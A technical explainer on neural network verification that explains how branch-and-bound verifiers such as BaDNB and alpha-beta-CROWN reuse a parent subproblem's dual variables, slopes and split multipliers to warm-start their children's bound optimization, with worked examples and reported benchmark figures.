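# Reusing a parent's bound optimization for its children in neural network verification

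## What does a verifier optimize when it bounds a subproblem, and what does a split change?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given region, or finding an input that breaks it. Verifiers, the programs that do this, usually split a hard case into subproblems, often many thousands, and compute a lower bound for each. They usually compute the bound with an iterative optimizer, which needs starting values. A subproblem differs from its parent, the subproblem it was split from, by one added constraint, so many verifiers start the optimizer from the parent's final values. This is called an inherited start, or warm start. A cold start ignores the parent's result and sets the starting values by a fixed rule. Whether inheritance helps depends on what the optimizer adjusts and how far the added constraint moves the best values.

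### The problem as a minimum

The most studied requirement is robustness of image classifiers. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph that the classifier MobileNetV2 labels "Siberian husky" and, after a small targeted change to the pixels, "wallaby". A proof of robustness has to show that no change up to a chosen size alters the label. Testing cannot do that, because there are far too many possible altered images to try.

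Verifiers reduce the question to whether one number is positive. Let f(x) be the network's score for the correct label minus its score for some wrong label. If the minimum of f over the region of allowed inputs is positive, the correct label scores higher than the wrong one for every input in the region. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats the requirement as one more layer of the network, so the task is always to show that f(x) > 0 on the region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) puts problems about control systems in the same form, with a box as the region.

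The activation function makes the minimum hard to find. The networks considered here alternate linear layers with ReLUs, where ReLU(y) = max(0, y). A ReLU is active when its input is at least 0, in which case it outputs the input unchanged, and inactive when its input is at most 0, in which case it outputs 0. Once the state of every ReLU is known, f is linear and its minimum is easy to find. But N undecided ReLUs allow up to 2^N combinations of states, and the general problem is NP-hard (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021, *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*).

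Before bounding f, a verifier computes intermediate bounds, which are a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the input of each hidden neuron. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active throughout the region, and if u ≤ 0, it is inactive throughout. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU can be in either state and is called unstable.

A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is enough to follow the rest by hand:

f = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(c) + 0.2

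a = x₁ + x₂ − 0.1,  b = x₁ − x₂ − 0.1,  c = x₁,  with x₁ and x₂ both in [−1, 1].

The inputs a and b each range over [−2.1, 1.9] and c over [−1, 1], so all three ReLUs are unstable. The true minimum of f is 0.1, so the property f > 0 holds. For x₁ ≤ 0, the term ReLU(c) vanishes and f is at least 0.2. For x₁ > 0, the sum ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is at least 0 and also at least a + b = 2x₁ − 0.2, so f is at least 0.2 − x₁ and at least x₁. The larger of these bounds is always at least 0.1, and f equals 0.1 at the point (0.1, 0). A verifier has to prove such properties without this convenient algebra, on networks with thousands of neurons.

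### Relaxing the ReLU

The standard move is to replace the bent graph of an unstable ReLU by a convex region that contains it. For input y and output h the tightest such region is a triangle, with three inequalities:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ y,  h ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

The third is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. If a triangle replaces each unstable ReLU, minimizing f becomes a linear program (LP), which standard solvers handle.

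The same triangle follows from the exact formulation used by solvers for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), in which some variables must be whole numbers. Huchette and colleagues describe the usual encoding, which gives each ReLU a binary variable s and requires h ≥ 0, h ≥ y, h ≤ y − l(1 − s) and h ≤ u·s. Setting s = 1 forces h = y, and setting s = 0 forces h = 0. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the largest possible h for each y lies on the upper line of the triangle.

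A relaxation gives only a lower bound because it minimizes over a larger set, which includes every combination of neuron values the network can produce and also some that no input produces. The minimum over this set can only be lower than or equal to the true one. A positive result therefore proves the property, while a negative result leaves it undecided, since the minimum may occur at one of the impossible combinations. Such a method is called sound because it never certifies a false property, and incomplete because it fails to certify some true ones.

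LP solvers are slow on large networks, so verifiers now mostly use faster methods. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds each unstable ReLU with only one line below and one above. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is h ≥ α·y, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1, since every such line lies on or below the ReLU.

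CROWN then works backward from the output, layer by layer. The output coefficient A is the weight that the calculation so far has placed on a ReLU's output. When A is positive, a lower ReLU output lowers f, so CROWN substitutes the lower line if A is positive or zero and the upper line if A is negative. Each layer's substitutions leave a linear function of the layer before, and the last ones give a lower bound on f that is linear in the network's input. The minimum of a linear function over a box or a ball has a closed form, so CROWN needs no solver.

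In the example one backward step is enough:

| Neuron | Limits on the input | Output coefficient A | Line that CROWN substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −2.1 to 1.9 | +1 | lower: α₁·a |
| b | −2.1 to 1.9 | +1 | lower: α₂·b |
| c | −1 to 1 | −1 | upper: 0.5·c + 0.5 |

Putting the lines into f gives

f ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂ − 0.1) + α₂(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) − 0.5x₁ − 0.5 + 0.2

 = (α₁ + α₂ − 0.5)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂ − 0.1(α₁ + α₂) − 0.3.

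Over the box, the worst choice of x₁ and x₂ turns each coefficient into minus its absolute value. The bound for the whole problem, before any split, is therefore

−|α₁ + α₂ − 0.5| − |α₁ − α₂| − 0.1(α₁ + α₂) − 0.3.

Everything in this expression is fixed except the slopes. Those are what the verifier optimizes.

### Choosing the slopes

Zhang and colleagues chose the slope α of each ReLU's lower line without optimization, setting α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. This rule minimizes the area between the ReLU and its lower line, which is α·l²/2 on the negative side plus (1 − α)·u²/2 on the positive side. The total area is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. On two large ReLU networks, the rule let them certify robustness to perturbations 19 to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin could. Fast-Lin is an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one.

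For a and b, the upper limit 1.9 is smaller than 2.1, so the default slopes are (0, 0) and the bound is −0.8. Fast-Lin's slopes would be 0.475 each, for a bound of −0.845. Slopes of (0.25, 0.25) remove both absolute values and give a better bound, −0.35, even though their lines leave a larger area under the ReLU than slopes of 0 do. The area rule misses them because it sets each neuron's slope from that neuron's limits alone, and those limits don't show that the slopes on a and b can together cancel the −0.5x₁ that comes from c.

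An optimizer finds such values by repeated small steps. The bound in the example is concave with kinks, so it has no gradient at some points. The optimizer instead follows a supergradient, the counterpart of a gradient for such functions. From (0, 0), steps of 0.1 in both slopes take the bound from −0.8 to −0.62, then −0.44, then −0.46. The last step passes the kink at α₁ + α₂ = 0.5, and only smaller steps will close the remaining gap. Each update, with the passes through the network that it needs, is one bounding iteration. On a real network, these iterations account for much of the computation in verification.

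No choice of slopes gives a bound above −0.35 in this example, and a full LP solver would do no better. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the intermediate bounds held fixed, the best parameters of their bound-propagation method give exactly the optimum of the triangle LP. The LP attains −0.35 at the point (0.1, 0), where the true ReLU(c) is 0.1 but the upper line allows 0.55. This difference of 0.45 accounts for the entire gap between the bound and the true minimum.

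### Why a bad start is still a safe one

Every pair of slopes in the example gives a valid lower bound on f. Even the worst pair, (1, 1), gives f ≥ −2, which is correct but too loose to be useful. This is an instance of weak duality, a general fact about constrained minimization that makes it safe to reuse a parent's values for its children.

To find a lower bound on the minimum of f(x) subject to a constraint g(x) ≤ 0, we can drop the constraint and minimize f(x) + λ·g(x) instead, for some fixed λ ≥ 0. At every point that satisfies the constraint, the added term is zero or negative, so the new minimum cannot exceed the original one. Every λ ≥ 0 therefore gives a lower bound, and the best λ gives the highest. λ is called a dual variable, or multiplier. For an equality constraint g(x) = 0, the added term is zero at every point that satisfies the constraint, so λ may have either sign.

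The slopes also belong to this family. The triangle's two lower edges, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ y, have multipliers μ and γ in the LP, respectively, and Wang and colleagues show that the corresponding slope is α = γ/(μ + γ). The slope ranges from 0, when all the weight is on h ≥ 0, to 1, when all of it is on h ≥ y.

The verifier can therefore stop the optimizer at any time and keep a valid bound. De Palma and colleagues point out that any value of their dual variables gives a lower bound, and Wang and colleagues note that soundness does not require convergence. For the same reason, the optimizer can safely start from any admissible values, whether they are inherited from a parent, set by CROWN's rule or chosen at random. A poor start cannot lead the verifier to certify a false property, but it can require more iterations or leave the bound looser when the iterations run out, and a looser bound may force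 further splits.

This depends on two conditions. The values must be admissible, so a slope has to stay between 0 and 1. The intermediate bounds must also be valid for the subproblem. The parent's intermediate bounds are always valid for a child, because the child covers only part of the parent's inputs.

### Branch and bound

When the best bound is negative, as −0.35 is, a complete verifier divides the problem using branch and bound. It picks an unstable ReLU and creates two children, one that constrains the ReLU's input to be at least 0 and one that constrains it to be at most 0. It bounds both, discards any child whose lower bound is positive, and splits the rest again. It also evaluates the real network at input points found during bounding, because a single point with negative f is a counterexample and ends the search. Otherwise the search ends when no undecided subproblem is left. If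 every ReLU in a subproblem has a fixed state, nothing remains to relax, and the bound can be exact. In principle the procedure always reaches an answer, although often not within the time allowed.

A verifier can cut the input box instead, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes. De Palma and colleagues cite earlier evidence that splitting ReLUs works better on convolutional networks with around a thousand neurons. Below, a split always means fixing one unstable ReLU as active or inactive.

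The number of subproblems can be very large. Wang and colleagues tested 100 properties of a small image classifier for up to an hour each, and the faster version of their verifier went through about 208,000 branches per property on average. Modern verifiers handle this partly by working on many subproblems at once. In α,β-CROWN, which grew out of this work, thousands of subproblems share the same matrix multiplications on a graphics processor, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). The tool is still under active development, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes it as a combination of bound propagation, slopes tuned by gradient ascent, branch and bound, and cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation.

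De Palma and colleagues tested whether, with so many subproblems, a verifier does better to skip the optimizer and use the bounds from one backward pass. They compared the two approaches on three networks, again with a limit of one hour per property. One-pass bounds from CROWN and a similar method left 66, 84 and 53 percent of the properties undecided, while a supergradient optimizer running 160 iterations per subproblem left 19, 12 and 3 percent. The gap is wide enough to show that the time saved on each subproblem does not make up for the looser bounds. It does not isolate the effect of optimizing, however, because the iterative solver also started each child from its parent's dual variables, and a one-pass method has nothing comparable to reuse.

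### What a split changes

Take the example and split c. In the active child, ReLU(c) is simply x₁, and the upper line 0.5·c + 0.5 disappears. The same calculation as before now gives the bound

−|α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂| − 0.1(α₁ + α₂) + 0.2,

whose best value is 0.1, at slopes (0.5, 0.5). In the inactive child ReLU(c) is 0 and the bound is

−|α₁ + α₂| − |α₁ − α₂| − 0.1(α₁ + α₂) + 0.2,

whose best value is 0.2, at slopes (0, 0). Both are positive, so one split proves the property.

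Splitting on a instead would not have improved the bound. The LP reaches −0.35 at (0.1, 0), where a is exactly 0. That point belongs to both children, so their best bounds stay at −0.35. Verifiers therefore usually choose which ReLU to split by quickly estimating how much each candidate would raise the bound.

In the optimizer's problem, a split replaces one neuron's relaxation with an exact line and adds a constraint on that neuron's input, here x₁ ≥ 0 or x₁ ≤ 0. The two bounds above use only the exact line and happen to be tight enough without the constraint. In general the constraint matters, and β-CROWN, the bounding method inside α,β-CROWN, enforces it through a non-negative split multiplier β.

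After a split, the network's weights, the input region and the relaxations of the other neurons can all stay the same. Keeping the other relaxations is partly a choice, because in a deeper network, fixing one ReLU can narrow the limits l and u of every neuron in later layers, and each narrower limit gives a tighter triangle. An earlier verifier, BaBSR, recomputed those limits after every split, which can mean thousands of extra bound computations per subproblem on medium-sized convolutional networks. De Palma and colleagues compute them once, before the first split. Wang and colleagues do almost the same, but afterward update the limits of only the neuron they split. Both groups accept looser relaxations so that they can process more subproblems, and both found this worthwhile on most of the networks they tested. The choice also affects inheritance, because with the other limits frozen, the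 child's optimization problem differs very little from the parent's apart from the split neuron.

That closeness is the reason to start a child's optimization from its parent's solution, but a small change in the problem can still cause a large change in the answer. In the example, the split on c left the relaxations of a and b unchanged, but the best slopes for a and b moved from (0.25, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.5) in one child and to (0, 0) in the other, because the parent's slopes had been balancing a term that came from c.

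What a child can inherit from its parent depends on how the verifier computes bounds. Verifiers based on Lagrangian decomposition make two copies of a neuron's input and penalize any disagreement between them. They finish with a dual variable ρ for each pair of copies, which is the multiplier on that disagreement. α,β-CROWN finishes with slopes and the multipliers β of the splits already made. A verifier that calls an LP or MILP solver has the solver's state, such as which constraints were tight at the optimum, and the solver can resume from this state after a constraint changes.

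## How do verifiers based on Lagrangian decomposition reuse the parent's dual variables?

In a verifier based on Lagrangian decomposition, each hidden neuron has an agreement multiplier ρ. A child has the same hidden neurons as its parent, so it can start with the parent's multipliers unchanged. Its first bound is then at least as high as the parent's, provided the intermediate bounds do not loosen. Often the two bounds are equal, and the split improves the child's bound only after more iterations. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of dual for verification, and De Palma and colleagues later built a complete verifier, BaDNB, around it.

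### The bound as a function of ρ

In the triangle LP, each hidden neuron's input y appears in two places. The linear layer before the neuron determines y, and the triangle around the ReLU uses y to restrict the output h. Lagrangian decomposition gives each place its own copy, y_A in the linear layer and y_B in the triangle, and requires y_A = y_B. It then drops this requirement and puts a price on breaking it:

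q(ρ) = min [ f + Σ ρ·(y_B − y_A) ].

The sum runs over all hidden neurons. The minimum runs over the inputs in the allowed region and over all copies and outputs that satisfy their own layer's constraints. By weak duality, q(ρ) is a lower bound on f for every ρ, positive or negative. The best ρ gives exactly the optimum of the triangle LP.

With the copies unlinked, the minimum separates into small independent problems. One concerns the input. It asks for the minimum of a linear function of x over the region, which for a box means choosing the lower or upper limit of each coordinate by the sign of its weight. The others concern single neurons. An unstable neuron contributes the smallest value of ρ·y_B + A·h over its triangle, where A is the output coefficient. In the last hidden layer, A is the neuron's weight in f. In earlier layers it is −Σ ρⱼwⱼ, where j runs over the neurons of the next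 layer and wⱼ is the weight of the connection to neuron j. A linear function on a triangle has its minimum at a vertex, so the verifier only compares three numbers:

| Vertex (y, h) | Value of ρ·y + A·h |
|---|---|
| (l, 0) | ρ·l |
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (u, u) | (ρ + A)·u |

For a stable neuron, the triangle shrinks to a line segment and the verifier compares its two ends.

All three vertices lie on the graph of the ReLU itself, so at a fixed ρ the triangle gives the same bound as the exact ReLU. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022), in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, write the same dual with the exact ReLU and get the same candidates, the two ends of the interval and 0. The bound is loose because the minimization chooses each neuron's y_B without regard to the input or the other neurons. This independence also makes it possible to find the minimum by quickly comparing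 the candidates. When Jordan and colleagues replaced the separate intervals with zonotopes, shapes that record how neurons vary together, finding the exact inner minimum became NP-hard, so they had to relax the problem again, for instance by treating the neurons in pairs.

For the network from the previous section, with multipliers ρ_a, ρ_b and ρ_c, the dual is

q = 0.2 + 0.1(ρ_a + ρ_b) − |ρ_a + ρ_b + ρ_c| − |ρ_a − ρ_b|

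 + min(−2.1ρ_a, 0, 1.9(ρ_a + 1)) + min(−2.1ρ_b, 0, 1.9(ρ_b + 1)) + min(−ρ_c, 0, ρ_c − 1).

The first line comes from the constant in f and the problem over x, and the second line comes from the three neurons. At ρ = (−0.25, −0.25, 0.5), the value is −0.35, which is the LP optimum.

### Where the root starts

The root, the problem before any split, has no parent. De Palma and colleagues start it from a CROWN pass, which already contains a complete set of multipliers. For each neuron, they take

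ρ = −A × (slope of the line that CROWN substituted).

They prove that q at this ρ equals CROWN's bound, and the vertex table shows that each neuron contributes the same constant to both. If A is positive or zero, CROWN uses the lower line with slope α. The smallest of the three values −αA·l, 0 and (1 − α)A·u is then 0, so the neuron contributes 0 to q. CROWN's lower line has no constant term, so it also contributes 0. If A is negative, CROWN uses the upper line, whose slope is u/(u − l). The values at (l, 0) and (u, u) then both equal A·u|l|/(u − l), which is what the upper line's constant term adds to CROWN's bound. The single backward pass that produces A also produces every ρ.

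In the example, CROWN's default slopes of 0 for a and b give ρ = (0, 0, 0.5) and the bound −0.8, as before. Bunel and colleagues had used Wong and Kolter's one-pass method for the same purpose. Like Fast-Lin, that method gives a neuron's lower and upper lines the same slope. CROWN takes about as much computation and gave much tighter bounds on average in the later tests.

### Two solvers for the same dual

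The function q is concave with kinks, and its supergradient is easy to read off. For each neuron it is the disagreement y_B − y_A at the point where the inner minimum occurs. One iteration of the supergradient solver has three steps:

1. Compute every A from the current ρ, which takes the same operations as a backward pass.
2. Choose the best corner of the input box and the best vertex for each neuron, and push the chosen outputs through the linear layers to get the copies y_A.
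3. Replace each ρ by ρ + step × (y_B − y_A).

Where y_B is larger than y_A, the update penalizes a large y_B more, which pushes the copies together. In the example, with ρ = (0, 0, 0.5), the input problem is to minimize −0.5x₁. One solution is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, since x₂ doesn't affect the objective. The linear copies are then y_A = (0.9, 0.9, 1). The minimum is at the vertex (0, 0) for a and b and at (1, 1) for c, so y_B = (0, 0, 1). The disagreement y_B − y_A is (−0.9, −0.9, 0), and a step of 0.1 gives ρ = (−0.09, −0.09, 0.5). The bound rises from −0.8 to −0.638. In CROWN's terms, the slopes on a and b rise from 0 to 0.09.

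For the third step, both groups use Adam, a gradient method that scales each update by running averages of earlier gradients. Even so, y_B jumps from one vertex to another whenever ρ crosses a kink, and a badly chosen step size can make the bound oscillate.

The proximal solver avoids these jumps by adding a term (y_B − y_A)²/(2η) for each neuron to the inner problem, where η is a constant that the user sets. The penalized problem has no closed-form solution, so the solver improves the copies gradually, one layer at a time. For each layer, it finds the best vertices by the same comparison as before, with ρ + (y_B − y_A)/η in place of ρ, and moves the copies part of the way toward them. Because the penalty is quadratic, the best fraction to move has a closed form. After two passes over the layers, the solver updates each ρ to ρ + (y_B − y_A)/η. A larger η makes the inner problem easier but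 allows only small changes in ρ.

The proximal solver finishes by evaluating q(ρ) itself, with the plain vertex comparison, because a partly solved inner problem does not yield a valid lower bound. Its iterations take longer than supergradient steps, but in tests on single bounds where each method had the same average time, it produced tighter bounds on average.

### The inherited bound cannot drop

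Splitting a neuron leaves each child with one of the two lower edges of the neuron's triangle. The active child keeps the edge from (0, 0) to (u, u), and the inactive child keeps the edge from (l, 0) to (0, 0). The split's constraint on the neuron's input restricts y_B directly, so the child needs no additional multiplier and can use the parent's ρ unchanged.

The proximal solver also ends with a set of partly averaged copies, but De Palma and colleagues describe passing on only the dual variables. Their algorithm sets the first copies from the starting ρ. The parent's copies would not always be usable, because the split can remove the part of the triangle containing the split neuron's pair (y_B, h).

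Suppose that no intermediate bound is looser in the child than in the parent. Then, at any fixed ρ,

q_child(ρ) ≥ q_parent(ρ).

To prove this, note that both sides are minima of the same expression, f + Σ ρ·(y_B − y_A). Only the sets of allowed points can differ:

- The input region and the linear layers are the same in both.
- For a neuron that was unstable in the parent and that the verifier did not split, the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. If the interval does not grow, neither does this set. The same holds for a stable neuron and its segment.
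- For the split neuron, the child's set is an edge of the parent's triangle.

Every point that the child allows is therefore a point that the parent allows, and a minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower.

The proof fails if the verifier replaces the triangle with the line h = y without requiring y ≥ 0, because the line continues below the triangle for negative y. If the example's verifier fixed a as active without this constraint at ρ = (−0.25, −0.25, 0.5), neuron a would contribute 0.75 × (−2.1) = −1.575 instead of 0, and the bound would fall from −0.35 to −1.925, which is still valid but useless.

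Intermediate bounds that the verifier computes only once, at the root, always satisfy the condition, because a split changes only the split neuron's own limits and can only tighten them. If the verifier recomputes the bounds after each split, they may violate the condition. One-pass methods choose their lines by a rule, which can give a worse line for some inputs when the interval narrows. With limits of −1 and 1, Wong and Kolter's lower line is 0.5y. If the upper limit falls to 0.1, the line becomes about 0.09y, which is lower for every positive y. A limit in a later layer can loosen as a result. The verifier can prevent this by keeping the tighter of the old and new values of each limit.

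The inequality applies only to the starting value. Supergradient steps can lower the bound, and both published solvers return the bound at the last ρ rather than the best bound found. A verifier can safely keep the larger of the child's final bound and the parent's, since the parent's bound holds for every input in the child.

### Why the first bound often brings no gain

If the other neurons' limits stay the same, at least one of the two children starts at exactly the parent's bound, whatever ρ is. The parent's minimum for the split neuron occurs at some vertex, and each vertex remains in at least one child: (l, 0) in the inactive child, (u, u) in the active child, and (0, 0) in both. A child that keeps the minimizing vertex has the same minimum as the parent.

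The other child's bound may improve immediately if the parent's optimizer stopped early. Suppose it stopped at ρ = (−0.3, −0.3, 0.6), where the bound is −0.46 and the values at neuron c's three vertices are −0.6, 0 and −0.4. The inactive child keeps the vertex with value −0.6, so its bound stays at −0.46. The active child loses that vertex, so its minimum for c rises to −0.4 and its bound rises to −0.26.

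When the parent's optimizer has converged, even this gain usually disappears. Let ρ be optimal for the parent, and let (y, h) be the split neuron's values in an optimal solution of the triangle LP. By LP duality, (y, h) also minimizes ρ·y + A·h over the neuron's triangle. If the point is off the ReLU's graph, it lies either inside the triangle or on the upper edge between (l, 0) and (u, u). A linear function minimized partway along an edge is constant along that edge, and one minimized inside the triangle is constant everywhere. In both cases, (l, 0) and (u, u) also attain the minimum. The inactive child keeps (l, 0) and the active child keeps (u, u), so both start at the parent's bound.

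The split on c in the example is such a case. The LP solution has c = 0.1 and h = 0.55, a mixture of 45 percent of the vertex (−1, 0) and 55 percent of (1, 1). At ρ_c = 0.5 both vertices have the value −0.5, and both children start at −0.35. Their best bounds are 0.1 for the active child, at ρ = (−0.5, −0.5, 1), and 0.2 for the inactive one, at ρ = (0, 0, 0). Iterations in the child have to provide all of the improvement. A new CROWN pass would start the active child at −0.8, below the inherited bound, but the inactive child at 0.2, its best value.

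Ties also occur before any optimization. With multipliers from CROWN, (l, 0) and (u, u) tie for every unstable neuron with a negative A, as the calculation for the root showed. If a verifier split one of these neurons straight after the CROWN pass and kept the same ρ, both children would have the same bound as the parent.

Both children can start flat even when the verifier chose a good neuron to split. Splitting a neuron whose LP solution lies off the ReLU's graph removes that solution from both children, so both can improve, although both start flat. If the solution lies on the graph, as it does for neuron a in the example, at least one child cannot rise above the parent's best bound while the other limits stay fixed.

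A split can also contradict earlier ones, leaving the child's relaxation empty. The dual objective q(ρ) can then grow without limit. In some tests, De Palma and colleagues used the same solver to compute an upper bound for each subproblem, and discarded the subproblem when its lower bound exceeded its upper bound. This made the search tree slightly smaller but the runs slightly longer.

### Results with inherited multipliers

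The previous section's comparison of one-pass bounds with an optimizer comes from a larger test that De Palma and colleagues ran on OVAL, a benchmark of robustness properties for three convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. The networks, Base, Wide and Deep, have 3,172, 6,244 and 6,756 ReLUs, and each comes with 100 properties. The verifier bounded 300 subproblems at a time on Base and 200 on the other two. It ran either 100 proximal or 160 supergradient iterations per subproblem, which take roughly equal time. Every child started from its parent's dual variables, so the supergradient solver used a smaller first step.

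The comparison included DSG+, a supergradient method for an earlier dual by Dvijotham and colleagues, run for 260 iterations with the same kind of inheritance. That dual has two multipliers for each neuron, one for the linear layer and one for the ReLU. De Palma and colleagues prove that using its linear-layer multipliers as ρ in the decomposition gives a bound at least as high as the earlier dual's. The two baselines were WK + CROWN, which takes the better of two one-pass bounds, and Gurobi, a commercial solver, which solves the triangle LP to optimality.

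The table gives average times in seconds, with a timeout counted as the full hour, and the share of properties that timed out.

| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSG+ | 813 s, 20% | 639 s, 13% | 257 s, 4% |
| Supergradient | 776 s, 19% | 562 s, 12% | 229 s, 3% |
| Proximal | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |
| WK + CROWN | 2,418 s, 66% | 3,043 s, 84% | 2,055 s, 53% |
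| Gurobi | 1,352 s, 25% | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |

On the Base network, the three iterative solvers took nearly the same time. On Wide and Deep, the proximal solver took about a fifth less time than DSG+. All three solvers started from the parent's dual variables, so these differences come from the dual formulations and the solvers, not from the initialization.

Gurobi computed the tightest bounds and needed about 7,000 subproblems per property on Base, compared with 166,000 for the proximal solver, but it took far longer on each subproblem. WK + CROWN processed about 726,000, and De Palma and colleagues attribute part of its weaker performance to the fact that it doesn't inherit dual information from the parent.

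In the original study, Bunel and colleagues used the same batch sizes and iteration counts, and also started each child from its parent's dual variables. They ran the solvers on the larger dataset from which OVAL comes. Their absolute times are not comparable with those in the table, but the ranking is similar. The proximal solver took 14, 15 and 24 percent less time than DSG+ on the three networks.

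In the OVAL comparison above, the verifier recomputed the intermediate bounds after each split. A child's first bound could therefore rise because the triangles in later layers were tighter, even when splitting the neuron did not directly raise it. BaDNB keeps the root's intermediate bounds, so its children don't get this improvement. In a test with the proximal solver and a better rule for choosing splits, keeping the root's bounds raised the average number of subproblems on Wide from about 15,800 to 44,000, but the average time fell from 248 to 230 seconds. The average time also fell from 385 to 329 seconds on Base and from 18 to 11 seconds on Deep.

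BaDNB also varies the number of proximal iterations. It starts with a low count and tracks how much the bound has recently risen from parent to child. When that gain falls below what a longer run is likely to add, after allowing for the extra time the longer run takes, BaDNB raises the count. On Wide, this cut the average number of subproblems from 44,000 to about 11,300 and the time from 230 to 166 seconds. Spending more time on each bound was worthwhile deeper in the tree, where each split improves the bound less.

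### Active sets for a tighter relaxation

No choice of ρ can give a tighter bound than the triangle LP. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) therefore applies dual solvers to a tighter relaxation from Anderson and colleagues, which treats each ReLU together with the linear layer that feeds it. This relaxation has a constraint for every subset of a neuron's inputs, so the numbers of constraints and multipliers grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

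Their Active Set solver keeps multipliers for only a few of these constraints. It begins with a dual of the Big-M relaxation of the MILP encoding, which is equivalent to the triangle LP. After a set number of iterations, it finds the most violated additional constraint for each neuron, adds a multiplier for it and continues. This search takes time linear in the number of weights. A mask records which inputs belong to each constraint's subset.

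In branch and bound, De Palma and colleagues initialize each child's dual variables from the parent's bounding computation. Their description of this step does not mention the list of masks, which matters because a multiplier is meaningless without its constraint. If the child inherits both the masks and the multipliers, its starting bound again cannot be lower than the parent's. With the same mask, narrower limits only tighten a constraint, so the penalized objective is at least as high at every point the child allows. If the child starts with an empty list, the additional multipliers are in effect 0. The remaining multipliers were tuned together with them, so without them the bound may be lower than the parent's.

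The paper's combined verifier uses Big-M first and switches to Active Set in parts of the tree that look hard. The Big-M dual is the Active Set dual with no added constraints, so the parent's values are still a valid starting point after the switch and give the same bound. The solver can then add constraints.

The tighter relaxation reduced both solving time and timeouts on OVAL. With 100 Active Set iterations instead of 180 Big-M iterations, the average time fell from 827 to 422 seconds on Base, from 534 to 170 on Wide and from 253 to 227 on Deep. Timeouts fell from 19 to 7 percent on Base, from 12 to 3 percent on Wide and from 4 to 2 percent on Deep. On Base, the verifier needed about 9,500 subproblems per property instead of 68,600. More iterations did not always help. In the combined verifier, going from 100 to 600 Active Set iterations reduced the time on Base from 415 to 360 seconds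 but raised it on Wide from 163 to 181, and 1,650 iterations were slower than 600 on all three networks.

Each new mask adds a multiplier for every neuron in its layer and every subproblem in the batch, which uses up memory. The paper's other solver, Saddle Point, avoids this by storing only certain sums of the multipliers, but it depends more heavily on its start because it needs an upper limit on the multipliers, which it sets from their values after initialization. If an α multiplier starts above 0, it can never exceed its starting value, and a neuron's β multipliers can never exceed their starting sum. With a poor start, the other solvers in this section need more iterations, while Saddle Point may also be unable to reach the best bound.

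## How does α,β-CROWN reuse slopes and split multipliers?

α,β-CROWN starts each child from the parent's final slopes α and split multipliers β. The parent has no value for the multiplier of the new split, so α,β-CROWN starts that one at 0. As a result, a child's first bound can be lower than its parent's, which cannot happen when a child inherits ρ in Lagrangian decomposition. The formulas that Wang and colleagues published are enough to work out when the bound drops, by how much, and which starting value would prevent it.

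### The backward pass after a split

A split constrains one neuron's input y. In the active child, the constraint is −y ≤ 0, and β-CROWN adds −β·y to the function it minimizes. In the inactive child, the constraint is y ≤ 0, and β-CROWN adds β·y. By weak duality, every β ≥ 0 gives a valid lower bound on f.

Both terms are linear in y, so they fit into CROWN's backward pass at almost no cost. When the pass reaches a ReLU with output coefficient A, it replaces the output with a line and passes a weight on to the input y. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues go through the cases, which come to this:

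| State of the neuron | Weight on the input y | Added constant |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable, A ≥ 0 | αA | 0 |
| Unstable, A < 0 | A·u/(u − l) | −A·u·l/(u − l) |
| Stable and active, no split | A | 0 |
| Stable and inactive, no split | 0 | 0 |
| Split as active | A − β | 0 |
| Split as inactive | β | 0 |

The pass multiplies these weights by the network's weights to get the output coefficients of the preceding layer. A multiplier in a late layer therefore changes A for the earlier neurons that feed into it. If A changes sign for one of those neurons, the pass switches between that neuron's lower and upper line. The optimizer adjusts all slopes and multipliers together, and after each update it clips the slopes to [0, 1] and sets any negative multiplier to 0.

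For a neuron with A ≥ 0, the parent's choice of α sets the weight on y anywhere from 0 to A. In the active child, the weight can be anything up to A, including negative values, and in the inactive child it can be anything from 0 upward. Each child's range therefore includes the parent's and extends beyond it. But β = 0 sets the weight to A in the active child and to 0 in the inactive child, regardless of the parent's weight.

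### What a child receives

In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) replaced the Lagrangian decomposition solvers in the OVAL branch-and-bound framework with β-CROWN. They initialized the dual variables of each bounding computation to the parent's values. They computed the intermediate bounds with α-CROWN, which is CROWN with optimized slopes, and never updated them after a split.

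α,β-CROWN is a separate program but handles inheritance in much the same way. Its code stores the slopes and split multipliers with each open subproblem and loads them again for the children. For the multipliers, it creates an array of zeros and copies the parent's values into the first entries. All of the parent's splits still apply in the child, so those multipliers keep their meaning. The remaining entry belongs to the new split and stays at 0 until the first update. The slope of the neuron that the verifier has just split drops out of the calculation.

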